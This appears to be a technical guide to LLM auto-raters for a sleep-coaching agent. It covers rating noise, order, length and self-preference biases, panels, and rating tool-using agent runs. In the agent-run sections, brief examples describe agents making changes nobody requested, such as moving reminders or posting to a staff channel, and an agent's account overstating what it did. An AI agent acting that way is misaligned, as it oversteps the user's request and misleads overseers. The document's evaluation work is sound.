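Repeats reduce only the error that changes from run to run. Suppose an auto-rater scores replies from 1 to 5, and its scores for the same reply vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.6. It also makes a stable error on each reply, for example because it always misreads a certain sentence, and across replies these errors have a standard deviation of 0.4. If the two kinds of error are independent, the standard deviation of the total error in the average of *k* runs is

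total error = √(0.4² + 0.6²/*k*).

| Runs | Total error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.44 |
| No limit | 0.40 |

Averaging five runs cuts the error by a third, but no number of runs can bring it below 0.40. The reduction matters for decisions about single replies. Suppose a coach sends only replies that score at least 3.5, and one reply would average 3.0 over many runs. With normally distributed noise, that reply would pass about 20% of the time on a single run and about 3% of the time on an average of five. If the 3.0 is wrong because of a stable error, extra runs make the wrong decision more consistent.

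Tiwari's two small auto-raters were very consistent, but their scores correlated only weakly with people's. Over three runs, LLaMA-3-8B gave exactly the same score each time for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. The typical spread between runs was less than half a point out of 100. LLaMA, the more consistent of the two, was also less accurate. Its scores differed from the average human score by 27.7 points on average, compared with 18.6 for Qwen. Almost all of the error was the same from run to run, so paying for more runs would have barely reduced it.

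*When the Judge Changes* reports a similar result for majority votes on LLMBar, a set of pairs designed to mislead auto-raters. It measured how strongly errors correlated between runs of the same model at a temperature of 0.7. The correlation ρ was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. For numerical scores, averaging *k* runs multiplies the error by

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*).

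With ρ = 0.95, averaging five runs reduces the error by only 2%. In the example with noise of 0.6, ρ is 0.16/0.52, or 0.31, and averaging five runs reduces the error by 33%. Votes follow a different formula, but they also gain little when errors are strongly correlated. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. Mixing different models also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

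These correlations seem to conflict with *Rating Roulette*, where Qwen3-32B often contradicted itself at a similar temperature. Both results may be right, because the tasks and prompts differed and MT-bench has many close pairs. A team has to measure its own auto-rater's noise because it can't look that up in a paper.

### When the model changes

Changing the auto-rater model can change the scores even if the coach stays the same. *When the Judge Changes* compared successive versions of two model families on the same judging tasks. Accuracy on LLMBar rose from 46.3% with the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 61.7% with the 4-billion-parameter version. But on PandaLM, another set of pairs, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 76.9%, slightly below the 77.9% scored by the smallest. Successive MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 points on the pairwise tasks, and none of the differences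 was statistically significant.

Two auto-raters that are each right on 85% of yes/no questions can disagree on as many as 30% of them. A team that switches from one to the other could see its coach's scores jump even though the coach hasn't changed. Providers sometimes update a hosted model under the same name, so the switch can also happen without notice. Norman and colleagues warn of this but did not measure it, because all their runs fell within five weeks.

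### A procedure for checking consistency

A team can start by saving 100 to 200 of the coach's replies, including bad and borderline ones, with the tracker data and human ratings for each. The team then runs the auto-rater on the set three times, with caching off and at the temperature it plans to use. Norman and colleagues also recommend at least three runs, though they specify a temperature of 0. To estimate run noise, the team calculates the variance of each reply's scores across the runs, averages these variances and takes the square root. With 100 replies and three runs, the estimate should be within about 10% of the true value.

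One run per reply is usually enough when scores are averaged over many conversations. If the noise is substantial, three to five runs are a reasonable default for decisions about single replies. In the worked example, run noise falls below the stable error at three runs. If all three runs agree on a clear pass or fail, more runs are probably unnecessary.

Next, the team tests the auto-rater with a reworded instruction, reordered criteria, a different answer format, and different spacing and indentation in the replies. It compares the resulting score changes with those between plain repeats. If 8% of yes/no verdicts change between repeats and 9% change after rewording, the wording hardly matters. If 20% change after rewording, the wording is a large source of error, and the team should look for the ambiguous instruction or average over several versions. The team should also include some edits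 that ought to change the score, such as removing a hedge. For pairwise ratings, the team can compare three versions of the coach on each question and count how often the auto-rater ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A.

The log should record the following for every rating:

- the exact model version, provider and date
- the full prompt, temperature, caching setting and order of the replies
- the raw answer, the score that the software extracted, and any failure to extract one
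- the number of runs and the rule for combining them, including ties

Researchers can easily overlook an auto-rater's raw answers. In an experiment for *When the Judge Changes*, pairs of auto-raters debated their verdicts, and accuracy rose by up to 32 points between the first round and the last. But whenever the software couldn't read a first-round answer, it recorded a vote for the first option. The researchers didn't log these failures, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

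When the auto-rater's model changes, the team re-rates the fixed set with the new model, and with the old one if it is still available. Suppose each model rates 200 replies three times, and their majority verdicts on safety differ for 30 replies. The new model alone flags 21 of these, and the old one alone flags 9. If neither model were stricter, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. The new model flags 6 percentage points more replies overall, so a rise of that size on the team's dashboard could come entirely from the switch. To find out which model is more accurate on the fixed set, the team only needs human labels for the 30 replies where the models disagree, because both give the same verdict on the other 170.

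The team can also re-rate the fixed set every week to catch unannounced updates. With run noise of 0.6 and 100 replies, the difference between two weekly averages has a standard error of about 0.085 points, so a shift of more than about 0.17 is worth investigating. If the shift is real, the team should use the current model to re-rate a sample of older conversations before comparing this month's coach with last month's.

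## Finding and measuring an auto-rater's biases

To find an auto-rater's biases, a team needs separate tests that change something irrelevant, such as the order of two replies, because repeating a rating doesn't reveal bias. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 healthcare studies that used auto-raters, 36 of which reported no bias tests. Three tested for order effects, two for self-preference and one for length.

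### Answer order: a swap experiment

Suppose an auto-rater compares two versions of the sleep coach on the same 100 questions. It rates each pair of replies twice, once with version 1's first and once with version 2's first, and has to pick a winner each time.

| Winner in the two ratings | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Version 1 both times | 44 |
| Version 2 both times | 28 |
| Whichever reply came first | 22 |
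| Whichever reply came second | 6 |

The verdict flipped on 28 of the 100 pairs. The auto-rater chose whichever reply came first in 22 of these pairs and whichever came second in the other 6. Some of the flips are probably noise, but noise would favour each position about equally often, and would produce a split at least this uneven only about 0.4% of the time. This auto-rater therefore almost certainly favours the first position. It picked the first reply in 116 of 200 ratings, or 58%, a slightly weaker bias than the 62% that Norman and colleagues measured for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

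Version 1 would have won 66 to 34 if the team had always put it first, and tied 50 to 50 if the team had always put version 2 first. Version 1 wins 58% of the comparisons when both orders are averaged, the same as counting each flipped pair as half a win for each version.

Swapping therefore removes the bias from the overall comparison, but it can't determine which reply is better in the 28 flipped pairs. Rating each pair once in random order also removes the bias on average and takes half as many ratings, but the team then doesn't learn which verdicts depend on the order.

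One suspected cause is that most language models process text from left to right, so they can use the first reply when processing the second, but not the reverse. Patterns in the training data may also contribute.

### JudgeBiasBench

The same design works for other biases. *CALM*, the test framework in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), runs each judgment with and without an added bias and reports how often the verdict stays the same. A wrong verdict that stays wrong counts as robust, though. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, avoid this problem in their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, by looking only at verdicts that were right to begin with:

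bias sensitivity rate = correct verdicts that become wrong after the change / verdicts that were correct before it.

The tests used pairs of replies that people had already compared, with 500 pairs for each of 12 biases. Seven biases concern style: length, citations of authorities, attractive formatting, confident tone, flattery of the user, emotional tone and specific-looking detail. For these, Gemini 2.0 Flash added the feature to the worse reply and removed it from the better one. Two more tests changed the text around the replies. One added a claim that most people preferred the worse reply, and the other added a phrase that made the second reply look like a considered revision of the first. The remaining tests changed the order of the replies or had the better reply state its writer's gender or race.

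Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked the pairs with altered replies, and the researchers dropped those on which it no longer agreed with the human preference. This left 4,504 pairs in total. The table gives the bias sensitivity rate, in percent, for some of the 18 auto-raters. The last column gives each auto-rater's average rate across all the biases that apply to it.

| Auto-rater | Length | Formatting | Confident tone | Order | Overall |
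|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 5.9 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 9.1 | 12.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 9.0 | 25.4 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 22.4 | 17.7 | 45.8 | 22.2 |
| Prometheus 7B | 51.2 | 53.2 | 68.4 | 30.8 | 42.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-8B | 15.5 | 20.4 | 6.3 | n/a | 11.4 |

An auto-rater's overall rate is a poor guide to any particular bias. For example, o4-mini and Kimi K2 have almost the same average, but o4-mini is much more sensitive to length and Kimi K2 to order. Prometheus, which its developers trained specifically to judge text, did worst of the 18 models. None of these models is recent, so the strongest current auto-raters may have lower rates.

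Accuracy fell less than these rates suggest. The changes turned 384 of Claude's correct verdicts into wrong ones and 291 wrong verdicts into correct ones, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B, the counts were 766 and 303, and accuracy fell by about 10 points. Much of Claude's 10.2% may therefore be instability on close pairs rather than a consistent preference for longer or prettier replies.

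However, the check by Gemini 2.5 Pro could make the benchmark too easy. It removes pairs whose rewriting actually changed which reply was better, but it also removes pairs whose rewriting only caused Gemini to misjudge them. Those may be the pairs that other auto-raters are most likely to misjudge.

### Length and polish

People often prefer a thorough answer to a short one, so preference data can train an auto-rater to treat length as a sign of quality. A team can isolate the effect of length by padding a reply without adding information. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues added repetitive lists to 23 answers. The padding misled every auto-rater they tested at least some of the time, but it misled GPT-4 much less often than the others.

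A team can use the same experiment to correct for length. Suppose 100 words of padding raise the log-odds of winning by 0.30, and version 2 of the coach, whose replies are 100 words longer, wins 55% of comparisons. A 55% win rate is a log-odds of 0.20. Subtracting 0.30 gives −0.10, or a win rate of 47.5%, so version 2's lead came from its replies' length.

The estimate of length bias should come from padded replies rather than ordinary ones, because a longer ordinary reply may deserve a higher score. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026), three people rated programming feedback from nine teaching assistants and OpenAI's o1. Longer feedback tended to get higher ratings, though with only ten writers the correlation of 0.50 was not statistically significant. The teaching assistant who wrote the most, averaging 83 words, scored below one who averaged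 22. A correction that treated all the extra words as padding would penalise useful detail.

Polish can similarly mislead an auto-rater, because well-presented answers are often good ones. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites earlier research in which auto-raters preferred eloquent but less accurate answers, and a finding that auto-raters penalised expressions of uncertainty while people did not. An auto-rater could therefore mark down the sleep coach's hedged explanation of the user's tiredness.

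If formatting isn't one of the criteria, the team can easily deal with it by converting every reply to plain text before rating. Confidence is harder to deal with because removing hedges would change what the replies claim, so the auto-rater has to judge whether the confidence is justified. The team can give it the tracker data and a specific criterion about unsupported causes, then test it on pairs of replies that differ only in the hedge. The data should support the confident version in half of the pairs, so that an auto-rater can't pass by always preferring the hedged one.

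Training can also reduce these biases, but it may overcorrect. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples in which the worse reply had a misleading feature. Its bias sensitivity rate fell from 26.9% to 10.8%, but only to 20.7% after similar training without those examples. However, the trained model was more accurate on the altered pairs (77.4%) than on the originals (72.1%). It may have learned to treat a confident tone or neat formatting as a sign of a bad reply. That would raise its accuracy on the altered pairs, because the benchmark adds such features only to the worse reply. The filter may also explain some of the gain. Adding the same features to the better replies would show whether the model had learned to ignore them or to penalise them.

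### Visible model names

An auto-rater that sees "GPT-6 Astra" above one reply and the name of a small open model above the other may score the replies partly on the models' reputations. Evaluators can test for this by giving it the same reply under different names, or by swapping the names on a pair and keeping everything else fixed. If the scores change with the names, the auto-rater has this bias.

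JudgeBiasBench doesn't include such a test, but it has a similar one that adds a false claim about majority opinion without changing the replies. The claim reversed 19.5% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts, 22.6% of Kimi K2's and 8.8% of o4-mini's. A model name is a less direct hint, so its effect could well be smaller.

Blinding takes almost no effort, so there is no reason to accept the risk. The software can replace names with "A" and "B" and remove any sentence in which a model identifies itself. It should also remove labels such as "new version", which could have the same effect as names. Blinding doesn't remove self-preference, however, because a model may recognise its own style without a name.

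### Leniency

An auto-rater is lenient if it accepts too many bad answers. *Judging the Judges* (2024) describes leniency with two probabilities. The auto-rater gives the right verdict with probability *P*c. On the remaining answers, it marks them correct with probability *P*+, whether or not they are. An auto-rater that is neither lenient nor strict would have a *P*+ of 0.5.

The estimates for GPT-4 were 0.87 and 0.69, so it would pass a wrong answer 9% of the time (0.13 × 0.69) and fail a right one 4% of the time (0.13 × 0.31). The estimates for Llama 2 70B were 0.66 and 0.99, so it would pass about a third of wrong answers and fail almost no right ones. The paper suggests that models default to marking answers correct when their own criteria don't quite match the instructions.

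Testing an auto-rater for leniency requires a trusted verdict to compare with, so editing replies cannot reveal it. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) used two independent clinicians to provide that verdict. The study took 50 HealthBench conversations and deleted the second half of the user's last message in each. A good reply would acknowledge the gap, ask a question or express suitable uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered all 50 conversations and then rated all 200 replies.

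On a sample of 50 replies, the stricter clinician accepted 52% and the other accepted 70%. The four auto-raters accepted between 66% and 84%. All four were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician. Some of the sample's 33 different prompts were poor test cases, as 14 remained answerable after the deletion and 7 were writing or administrative tasks, for which expressing uncertainty was not quite the right standard. These prompts don't explain the leniency, because the gap between the auto-raters and the clinicians was wider on the ambiguous medical cases.

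The auto-rater in the cancer study was also lenient, but some auto-raters are too strict, as Gemini was with legal research. A team therefore needs human ratings to find out whether its own auto-rater is too lenient or too strict. If the problem is a vague criterion, a sharper definition and examples of replies that narrowly fail may help.

### Self-preference or better text?

A model may prefer its own replies because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model judging its own text against a much weaker model's could choose its own every time and be right. Some early studies would have counted this preference as bias.

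The most direct control is to use tasks with known answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) did this and found that stronger models favoured their own answers more, but much of this preference was justified. Harmful self-preference, where a model prefers its own wrong answer, occurred mainly on tasks the model was bad at.

A second control is needed for leniency. If a model wrongly accepts 15% of its own failures, that is self-preference only if it accepts fewer of other models' failures. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, therefore calculate a ratio:

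self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that it accepts / average share of unrelated models' failures that it accepts.

If the two rates are 15% and 10%, the ratio is 1.5. If both are 15%, the ratio is 1, which means the model is lenient but doesn't favour its own outputs. The denominator excludes other models from the same family because the auto-rater may favour those too.

### Self-preference with yes/no criteria

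Pombal and colleagues tested whether raters show favouritism even on yes/no criteria, using 12 models that each wrote and rated answers. On IFEval, a program can check every criterion, such as "no commas". Eleven of the 12 models had a ratio above 1 there, but only two were significantly above 1. The clearest case was Qwen3 235B, with a ratio of 1.30.

On LiveCodeBench, where each criterion is whether the code passes a particular test, GPT-5's ratio was 20, yet it was also the most accurate auto-rater, with 97% of its verdicts right. Its ratio would be 20 if, for example, it accepted 0.5% of other models' failures and 10% of its own. GPT-5 may have favoured its own style, or it may just have missed its own errors, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet often did on JudgeBench. In either case, the remedy is to use a different model as the auto-rater.

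No program supplies the right answers for health conversations, so for HealthBench the researchers used the majority verdict of five large models. GPT-5's ratio was 1.54, and it scored itself about 4 points higher than the panel of auto-raters did. Across models, self-preference changed scores by up to 10 points, enough to alter a close ranking. But Llama 4 Maverick had a ratio of 0.71, meaning it judged itself more harshly than it judged others. These figures are less certain than those for code because the reference verdicts also come from auto-raters, including some related to the models being tested.

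Self-preference was stronger for criteria that describe something a reply should not do, and for criteria about communication and emergency referrals. It was also much stronger in pairwise comparisons than in rubric ratings or direct scores. A coaching team could therefore rate replies individually and have people check the criteria about when to see a doctor. People could also check criteria on which several auto-raters often disagree, since self-preference tended to be stronger there.

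Asking the auto-rater to reason for longer is a less dependable remedy. It reduced harmful self-preference in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, but Pombal and colleagues found no such benefit from more reasoning effort on IFEval.

### Self-preference in medical answers and teaching feedback

Afrasyab's study of missing information shows why the correction for leniency matters. These are the shares of replies that GPT-5.5 and the other auto-raters accepted:

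| Replies written by | GPT-5.5 as auto-rater | Average of the other three | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 70% | 16 points |
| The other three models | 83% | 78% | 5 points |

GPT-5.5's acceptance rate for its own replies was 16 percentage points higher than the other auto-raters' rate for those replies. Its rate for other models' replies was also 5 points higher than theirs, so only about 11 points are specific to its own replies. The same calculation gives 11 points for Gemini, 4 for Grok and −2 for Claude.

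The association across the four models was statistically significant (p = 0.04). Afrasyab compared the real pairing of models and auto-raters with all 24 possible pairings, so the lowest possible p-value was 1/24, or about 0.04. GPT-5.5's effect was not significant on its own. Because it included only one model per company, the study also doesn't show whether an auto-rater favours only its own text or any text from its maker's models.

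The effect was still large enough to change a ranking. When GPT-5.5 was the only auto-rater of its own replies, it seemed to give overconfident answers in 14% of cases, the second-best result. When only the other three auto-raters scored it, the figure was 30%, close to the worst. When a panel did the rating, removing any one member did not change the order of the models.

In a larger study, *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) collected answers from five models to 3,800 questions and had nine auto-raters mark them as correct or incorrect. They compared each model's verdict on its own answer with the average verdict of auto-raters from other model families on the same answer, so differences in answer quality can't explain the result.

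Four of the five models rated their own answers more favourably, by 8 to 16 percentage points, while Qwen3-4B rated its own about 4 points less favourably. Five of the six comparisons between related models also showed more favourable ratings, by 4 to 12 points. In the sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was about 6 points harsher on Gemini 2.5 Flash. This comparison doesn't subtract general leniency, so some of the 8 to 16 points may be leniency like the 5 points that GPT-5.5 gave every model. The study is good evidence that self-rating can distort scores, but weaker evidence about how much of the distortion is self-preference.

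General leniency is easier to rule out in the programming feedback study. Teaching assistants wrote 270 pieces of feedback and o1 wrote 90, and the human raters did not know who had written each piece. o1 scored its own feedback higher than the human raters did and the assistants' feedback lower, whereas a generally lenient auto-rater would have scored both higher.

People rated o1's feedback highly, and only two of the nine assistants had a higher average. But o1's scores exaggerated its advantage over the assistants. Self-preference could explain this, though o1 may also have read the rubric differently, because the human raters had three rounds of practice and discussion and o1 had none. Self-preference can't explain why o1 also gave about equal scores to two assistants whom people rated far apart.

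Chen and colleagues suggest that auto-raters may favour familiar text, meaning text in which the model can easily predict each next word. If so, an auto-rater might also prefer text from other companies' models to text by people, because many models write in similar ways. The researchers tried GPT-4o and o3-mini as auto-raters on only 15 pieces of feedback before choosing o1 for the full set, so the study can't show whether using a different auto-rater would have helped. A team could test this by having people and several auto-raters score both human coaches' advice and the agent's replies, without telling them who wrote each one.

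### When a panel of auto-raters helps

A panel combines the verdicts of several auto-raters, usually by majority vote, which dilutes any one member's bias. On IFEval, a panel of five models from different families was at least as accurate as its individual members and reduced self-preference without eliminating it. Pombal and colleagues found that including accurate auto-raters mattered most and the variety of model families mattered less.

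A panel fails when its members make the same mistakes. Suppose three auto-raters each judge 80% of replies correctly. The table compares the case where their errors are independent with one where all three misjudge the same 15% of replies, for example because they all lack a certain medical fact, and the rest of their errors are independent.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors on 15% of replies |
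|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict is right | 90% | 84% |
| All three agree | 52% | 86% |
| Verdict is wrong when all three agree | 1.5% | 17% |

When its members share errors, the panel agrees more often but is less accurate. High agreement between auto-raters is therefore poor evidence that they are right. Li and colleagues warn about this in healthcare, where a GPT model often rates text from another GPT model and may have the same gaps in knowledge. Models from different companies can share errors too. In Afrasyab's sample, all four auto-raters accepted 31 of the replies, but the stricter clinician rejected 8 of those 31.

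Adding models to a panel may then achieve little. Philipp and colleagues tried every panel of three, five or seven models from a pool of seven. The best panel's kappa with the physicians' consensus was 0.695, and the best single model's was 0.694. Even that gain is probably overstated, because the researchers chose the best panel on the same 200 questions they used to measure it.

The voting rule also matters. When two votes out of four were enough to accept a reply, Afrasyab's panel had a kappa of 0.30 with the stricter clinician. When all four had to accept it, kappa was 0.56, about the same as for Grok alone. These figures come from only 50 replies, so their uncertainty is large. Requiring unanimity makes sense if the members are too lenient, but it also rejects more good replies. Judged against the more lenient clinician's ratings, the unanimous panel wrongly accepted 5 replies and wrongly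 rejected 9.

Before paying for a panel, a team can use its human-rated replies to check whether the members make different errors. If the main auto-rater misjudges 40 replies and a second one rates 30 of those correctly, the second adds useful information. If it rates only 5 correctly, the two mostly share their errors, and the money would be better spent on human ratings. The panel should also exclude the model that runs the coach and, where possible, other models from the same company.

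## Rating whole conversations and tool-using runs

An agent can write a good reply after doing the wrong thing. Suppose a user tells the sleep coach, "Compare my sleep this month with last month, and move my weeknight bedtime reminder to 10:45 pm." The coach fetches two months of tracker data, calculates the averages, changes the reminder on her phone and writes a reply. An auto-rater given only the reply can't check whether the coach fetched the right months or changed the right reminder. It needs the *run*, the record of everything the agent read, wrote and did, which researchers often call a trajectory. A multi-turn conversation is also a run, even if the agent uses no tools.

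### How a run differs from a reply

Runs can be long. The median computer task in *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for auto-raters, takes 121 steps, each with a screenshot. In the coach's run, the only sign of a mistake may be one wrong date in a request for data.

The steps also depend on each other. If the coach fetches this month's data twice, it can do the arithmetic correctly and still wrongly tell the user that her sleep hasn't changed. One error then makes several later steps wrong, so counting faulty steps overstates the number of mistakes.

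Some actions have effects outside the text. The coach might also move the weekend reminders without telling the user, who would find out on Saturday night. She could change the reminders back, but she couldn't undo an email the coach had sent to her doctor.

Finally, it may not be clear until the end of a run whether the agent succeeded. A sleep coach that asks three questions before giving any advice looks unhelpful after two turns but may turn out to be the better coach. Even a perfect rating of the whole run wouldn't show whether the user sleeps better, because that becomes clear only weeks later and isn't in the record.

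### Three ways to rate a run

A team can write a program that checks the final state, in this case by reading the phone's settings after the run and confirming that the weeknight reminder is at 10:45. This check takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it misses whatever its author didn't think to check, such as the weekend reminders. A program that compared all the settings before and after would catch those. It would still pass a coach that deleted every reminder and then recreated them all correctly, which is a risky way to change one. A simple program also can't judge the coach's written comparison of the two months.

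An auto-rater can instead read the whole record and give one verdict. It can accept an unexpected route to the right result and flag an action that nobody requested. But it can easily overlook a detail in a long record, and a single "fail" doesn't help the developer find the faulty step.

Rating each step helps with that. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), the auto-rater decides which subgoals a step serves, whether each subgoal is feasible at that point, and whether the step makes progress on it or completes it. This is demanding because a run can have hundreds of steps and tens of subgoals. A single request could include hundreds of screenshots, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could handle that.

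An auto-rater given each step in isolation misses faults that involve several steps, such as the coach putting the user's average at 6 hours 10 minutes in the second turn and 6 hours 40 minutes in the eighth. It may also penalise a sensible extra step, such as a second attempt after the tracker returned an error.

Step ratings also have to be combined, and an average can hide a serious fault. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) calculate the share of applicable rules that an agent satisfies at each step and average it over the run. If five rules apply at each of 50 steps and the coach breaks one of them once, it scores 0.996. That score would be reasonable if the coach had written a clumsy sentence, but not if it had sent a user's sleep data to a stranger.

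### AgentRewardBench

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed early test of auto-raters on agent runs. It covers 1,302 runs by four web agents on tasks such as shopping, posting on forums and using workplace software. Six experts labelled whether each run succeeded, whether it included unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether the agent got stuck in a loop. When a second expert labelled one agent's runs on one set of tasks, the two experts agreed on success 89.3% of the time. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), annotators agreed 88.4% of the time on 931 runs by phone agents.

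The researchers then tested how well 12 auto-raters judged whether a run had succeeded. They mainly measured precision, the share of passed runs that had succeeded, but also reported recall, the share of successful runs that the auto-rater passed. GPT-4o had the highest precision of the 12, at 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it passed were failures. Its recall was 83.1%. The official rule-based checks, which are programs written for each task, had a precision of 83.8% but a recall of only 55.9%. For example, one check required the answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence containing that name.

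The 70% ceiling partly reflects how often these agents failed. If 30% of the runs succeeded, GPT-4o's results imply that it wrongly passed about 15% of the failures. With the same error rates, its precision would be about 96% for an agent that succeeded 80% of the time. But a better agent's failures may be harder to spot, so the error rates might change.

Both methods also distorted the comparison between agents. These are the success rates, in percent, on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic copies of websites:

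| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as auto-rater | Rule-based checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1 | 64.1 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 50.0 | 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4 | 27.6 | 18.4 |

The rules underestimated every agent's success rate and the auto-rater overestimated it, but the size of the error varied by agent. Experts ranked GPT-4o above Qwen. The auto-rater reversed that order because it added 19 points to Qwen's success rate and only 8 to GPT-4o's. The rules also reversed it, because they underestimated GPT-4o by much more than Qwen. A team that saw the two methods agree might well trust the reversed ranking. Self-preference can't explain the auto-rater's mistake, since it overestimated its own model by less than it overestimated Qwen.

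Auto-raters made some errors by overlooking part of the request. When one user asked an agent to buy a box of cereal, the agent only put it in the shopping cart, but the auto-rater wrote that the agent had bought it. More generally, auto-raters tended to accept the agent's account of what it had done. This is a risk whenever the record includes the agent's reasoning or summary of the task, because an agent that misreads a page will also describe it wrongly. A team can reduce the risk by giving the auto-rater evidence that the agent didn't write, such as the tracker's raw output, and telling it to check the agent's statements.

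Giving a judge more evidence doesn't always help. When GPT-4o mini judged success, its precision was 64.5% with a screenshot of the final page and 62.1% with the screenshot plus a text outline. More than nine in ten of its side-effect warnings were false, whatever it was shown.

Later auto-raters seem more cautious. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested prompted auto-raters on 292 runs from the same benchmark. They identified successful runs with 77–89% precision but only 35–65% recall. The low recall may be because they received shortened text and no screenshots. Their F1 scores were 84–90% for detecting loops but only 27–34% for side effects. Kev-4B, a small model that returns probabilities, had the best F1 on success but flagged no side effects at the usual threshold of 0.5. Only 19 of the runs had side effects, so the scores for detecting them are imprecise.

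### Auto-raters that use tools

An auto-rater can itself be an agent that searches the record, opens selected screenshots and runs code, instead of reading the whole run in one prompt. For the sleep coach, it could recalculate both monthly averages from the tracker data and compare the phone's settings before and after the run.

AgentHorizon tests whether such tools help. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. The researchers then swapped the recordings within each pair, so each instruction appeared with a competent performance of the other task. After review, this produced 523 valid runs and 850 invalid ones. The invalid runs look complete, and an auto-rater can reject them only by comparing the details with the instruction. Without the instruction, Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, rated 98.9% of the runs successful.

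The table gives results, in percent, for the 528 hardest items. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two columns before it, so an auto-rater that accepts everything scores 50%.

| Auto-rater | Valid runs accepted | Invalid runs rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.4 | 80.7 | 68.6 |
| GPT-5.5 with tools | 71.8 | 90.0 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0 | 84.7 | 77.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with tools | 65.6 | 89.7 | 77.7 |
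| Qwen 3.6 27B | 93.8 | 61.5 | 77.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B with tools | 75.3 | 65.4 | 70.4 |

Tools helped GPT-5.5 a lot, made almost no difference to Gemini's balanced accuracy and made Qwen worse. The comparison doesn't show why, because the versions with and without tools also differed in how they selected screenshots and managed long records. Switching the tool software changed GPT-5.5's result by 3.7 points and Qwen's by 1.2.

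Auto-raters with similar balanced accuracy can also give very different success rates. Suppose an agent really succeeds in 60% of its runs. With the error rates in the table, GPT-5.5 with tools would report

0.6 × 71.8% + 0.4 × 10.0% = 47%,

while Qwen without tools would report

0.6 × 93.8% + 0.4 × 38.5% = 72%.

Side effects were again the hardest failures to identify. In one run, the person completed the requested work in a project-management app but also posted to an all-staff channel without being asked to. Claude Opus 4.7, which had tools, still rated the run a success. An auto-rater that looks for the requested result can stop checking once it finds it. Separate questions might help, such as "What did the agent change?" and "Did the user ask for each change?", though the benchmark didn't test this.

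AgentHorizon has some limits as evidence about deployed agents. People performed the tasks, so the runs don't include the loops, crashes and gradual drift that are common when agents fail. The auto-raters' tools also worked only on screenshots and lists of actions, so they couldn't reveal a wrong setting that never appeared on screen. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) partly solves this by giving the auto-rater a list of what changed in the agent's database. For a coach, the equivalent would be a list of every changed setting, sent message and saved note.

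Rating long runs also costs more than rating replies. *OSReward* (2026) tested 27 models as auto-raters on runs by computer-using agents and found that the reliable ones were expensive. The researchers trained open models that came closest to the reliable ones' accuracy at 30 to 60 times lower cost. A coaching team could also reserve the expensive auto-rater for runs where the agent changed something outside the conversation.

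### How errors add up over a conversation

Suppose an auto-rater checks each of the coach's turns for unsafe advice and wrongly flags 5% of faultless turns. If the team flags a conversation whenever any turn is flagged, and the errors are independent, the share of faultless ten-turn conversations that it flags is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

With 50 turns, the chance of at least one wrong flag would be 92%. To keep that chance at 5% over ten turns, the auto-rater could wrongly flag only about 0.5% of turns.

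If 10 of 100 ten-turn conversations each contained one unsafe turn and the auto-rater caught 80% of unsafe turns, it would flag about 9 of those 10 conversations, sometimes because of a false alarm on another turn. It would also flag 36 of the 90 conversations with no unsafe turns, so only one in five flagged conversations would contain an unsafe turn.

Errors within a conversation usually aren't independent. If the auto-rater objects to a phrase that the coach repeats in some conversations and never uses in others, the false alarms will cluster in the conversations with that phrase. In the extreme case, the auto-rater would wrongly flag either every turn of a faultless conversation or none, and only 5% of faultless conversations would be flagged. A team can check how accurate the combined verdict is by having people read some complete conversations and comparing their verdicts with it, in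 addition to checking the verdicts on single turns.

Checking every flagged turn a second time would also help. If the two checks made errors independently, both would wrongly flag a turn only 0.25% of the time, and about 2.5% of faultless ten-turn conversations would be flagged. A different model or a person should do the second check, since the same model tends to repeat its errors.

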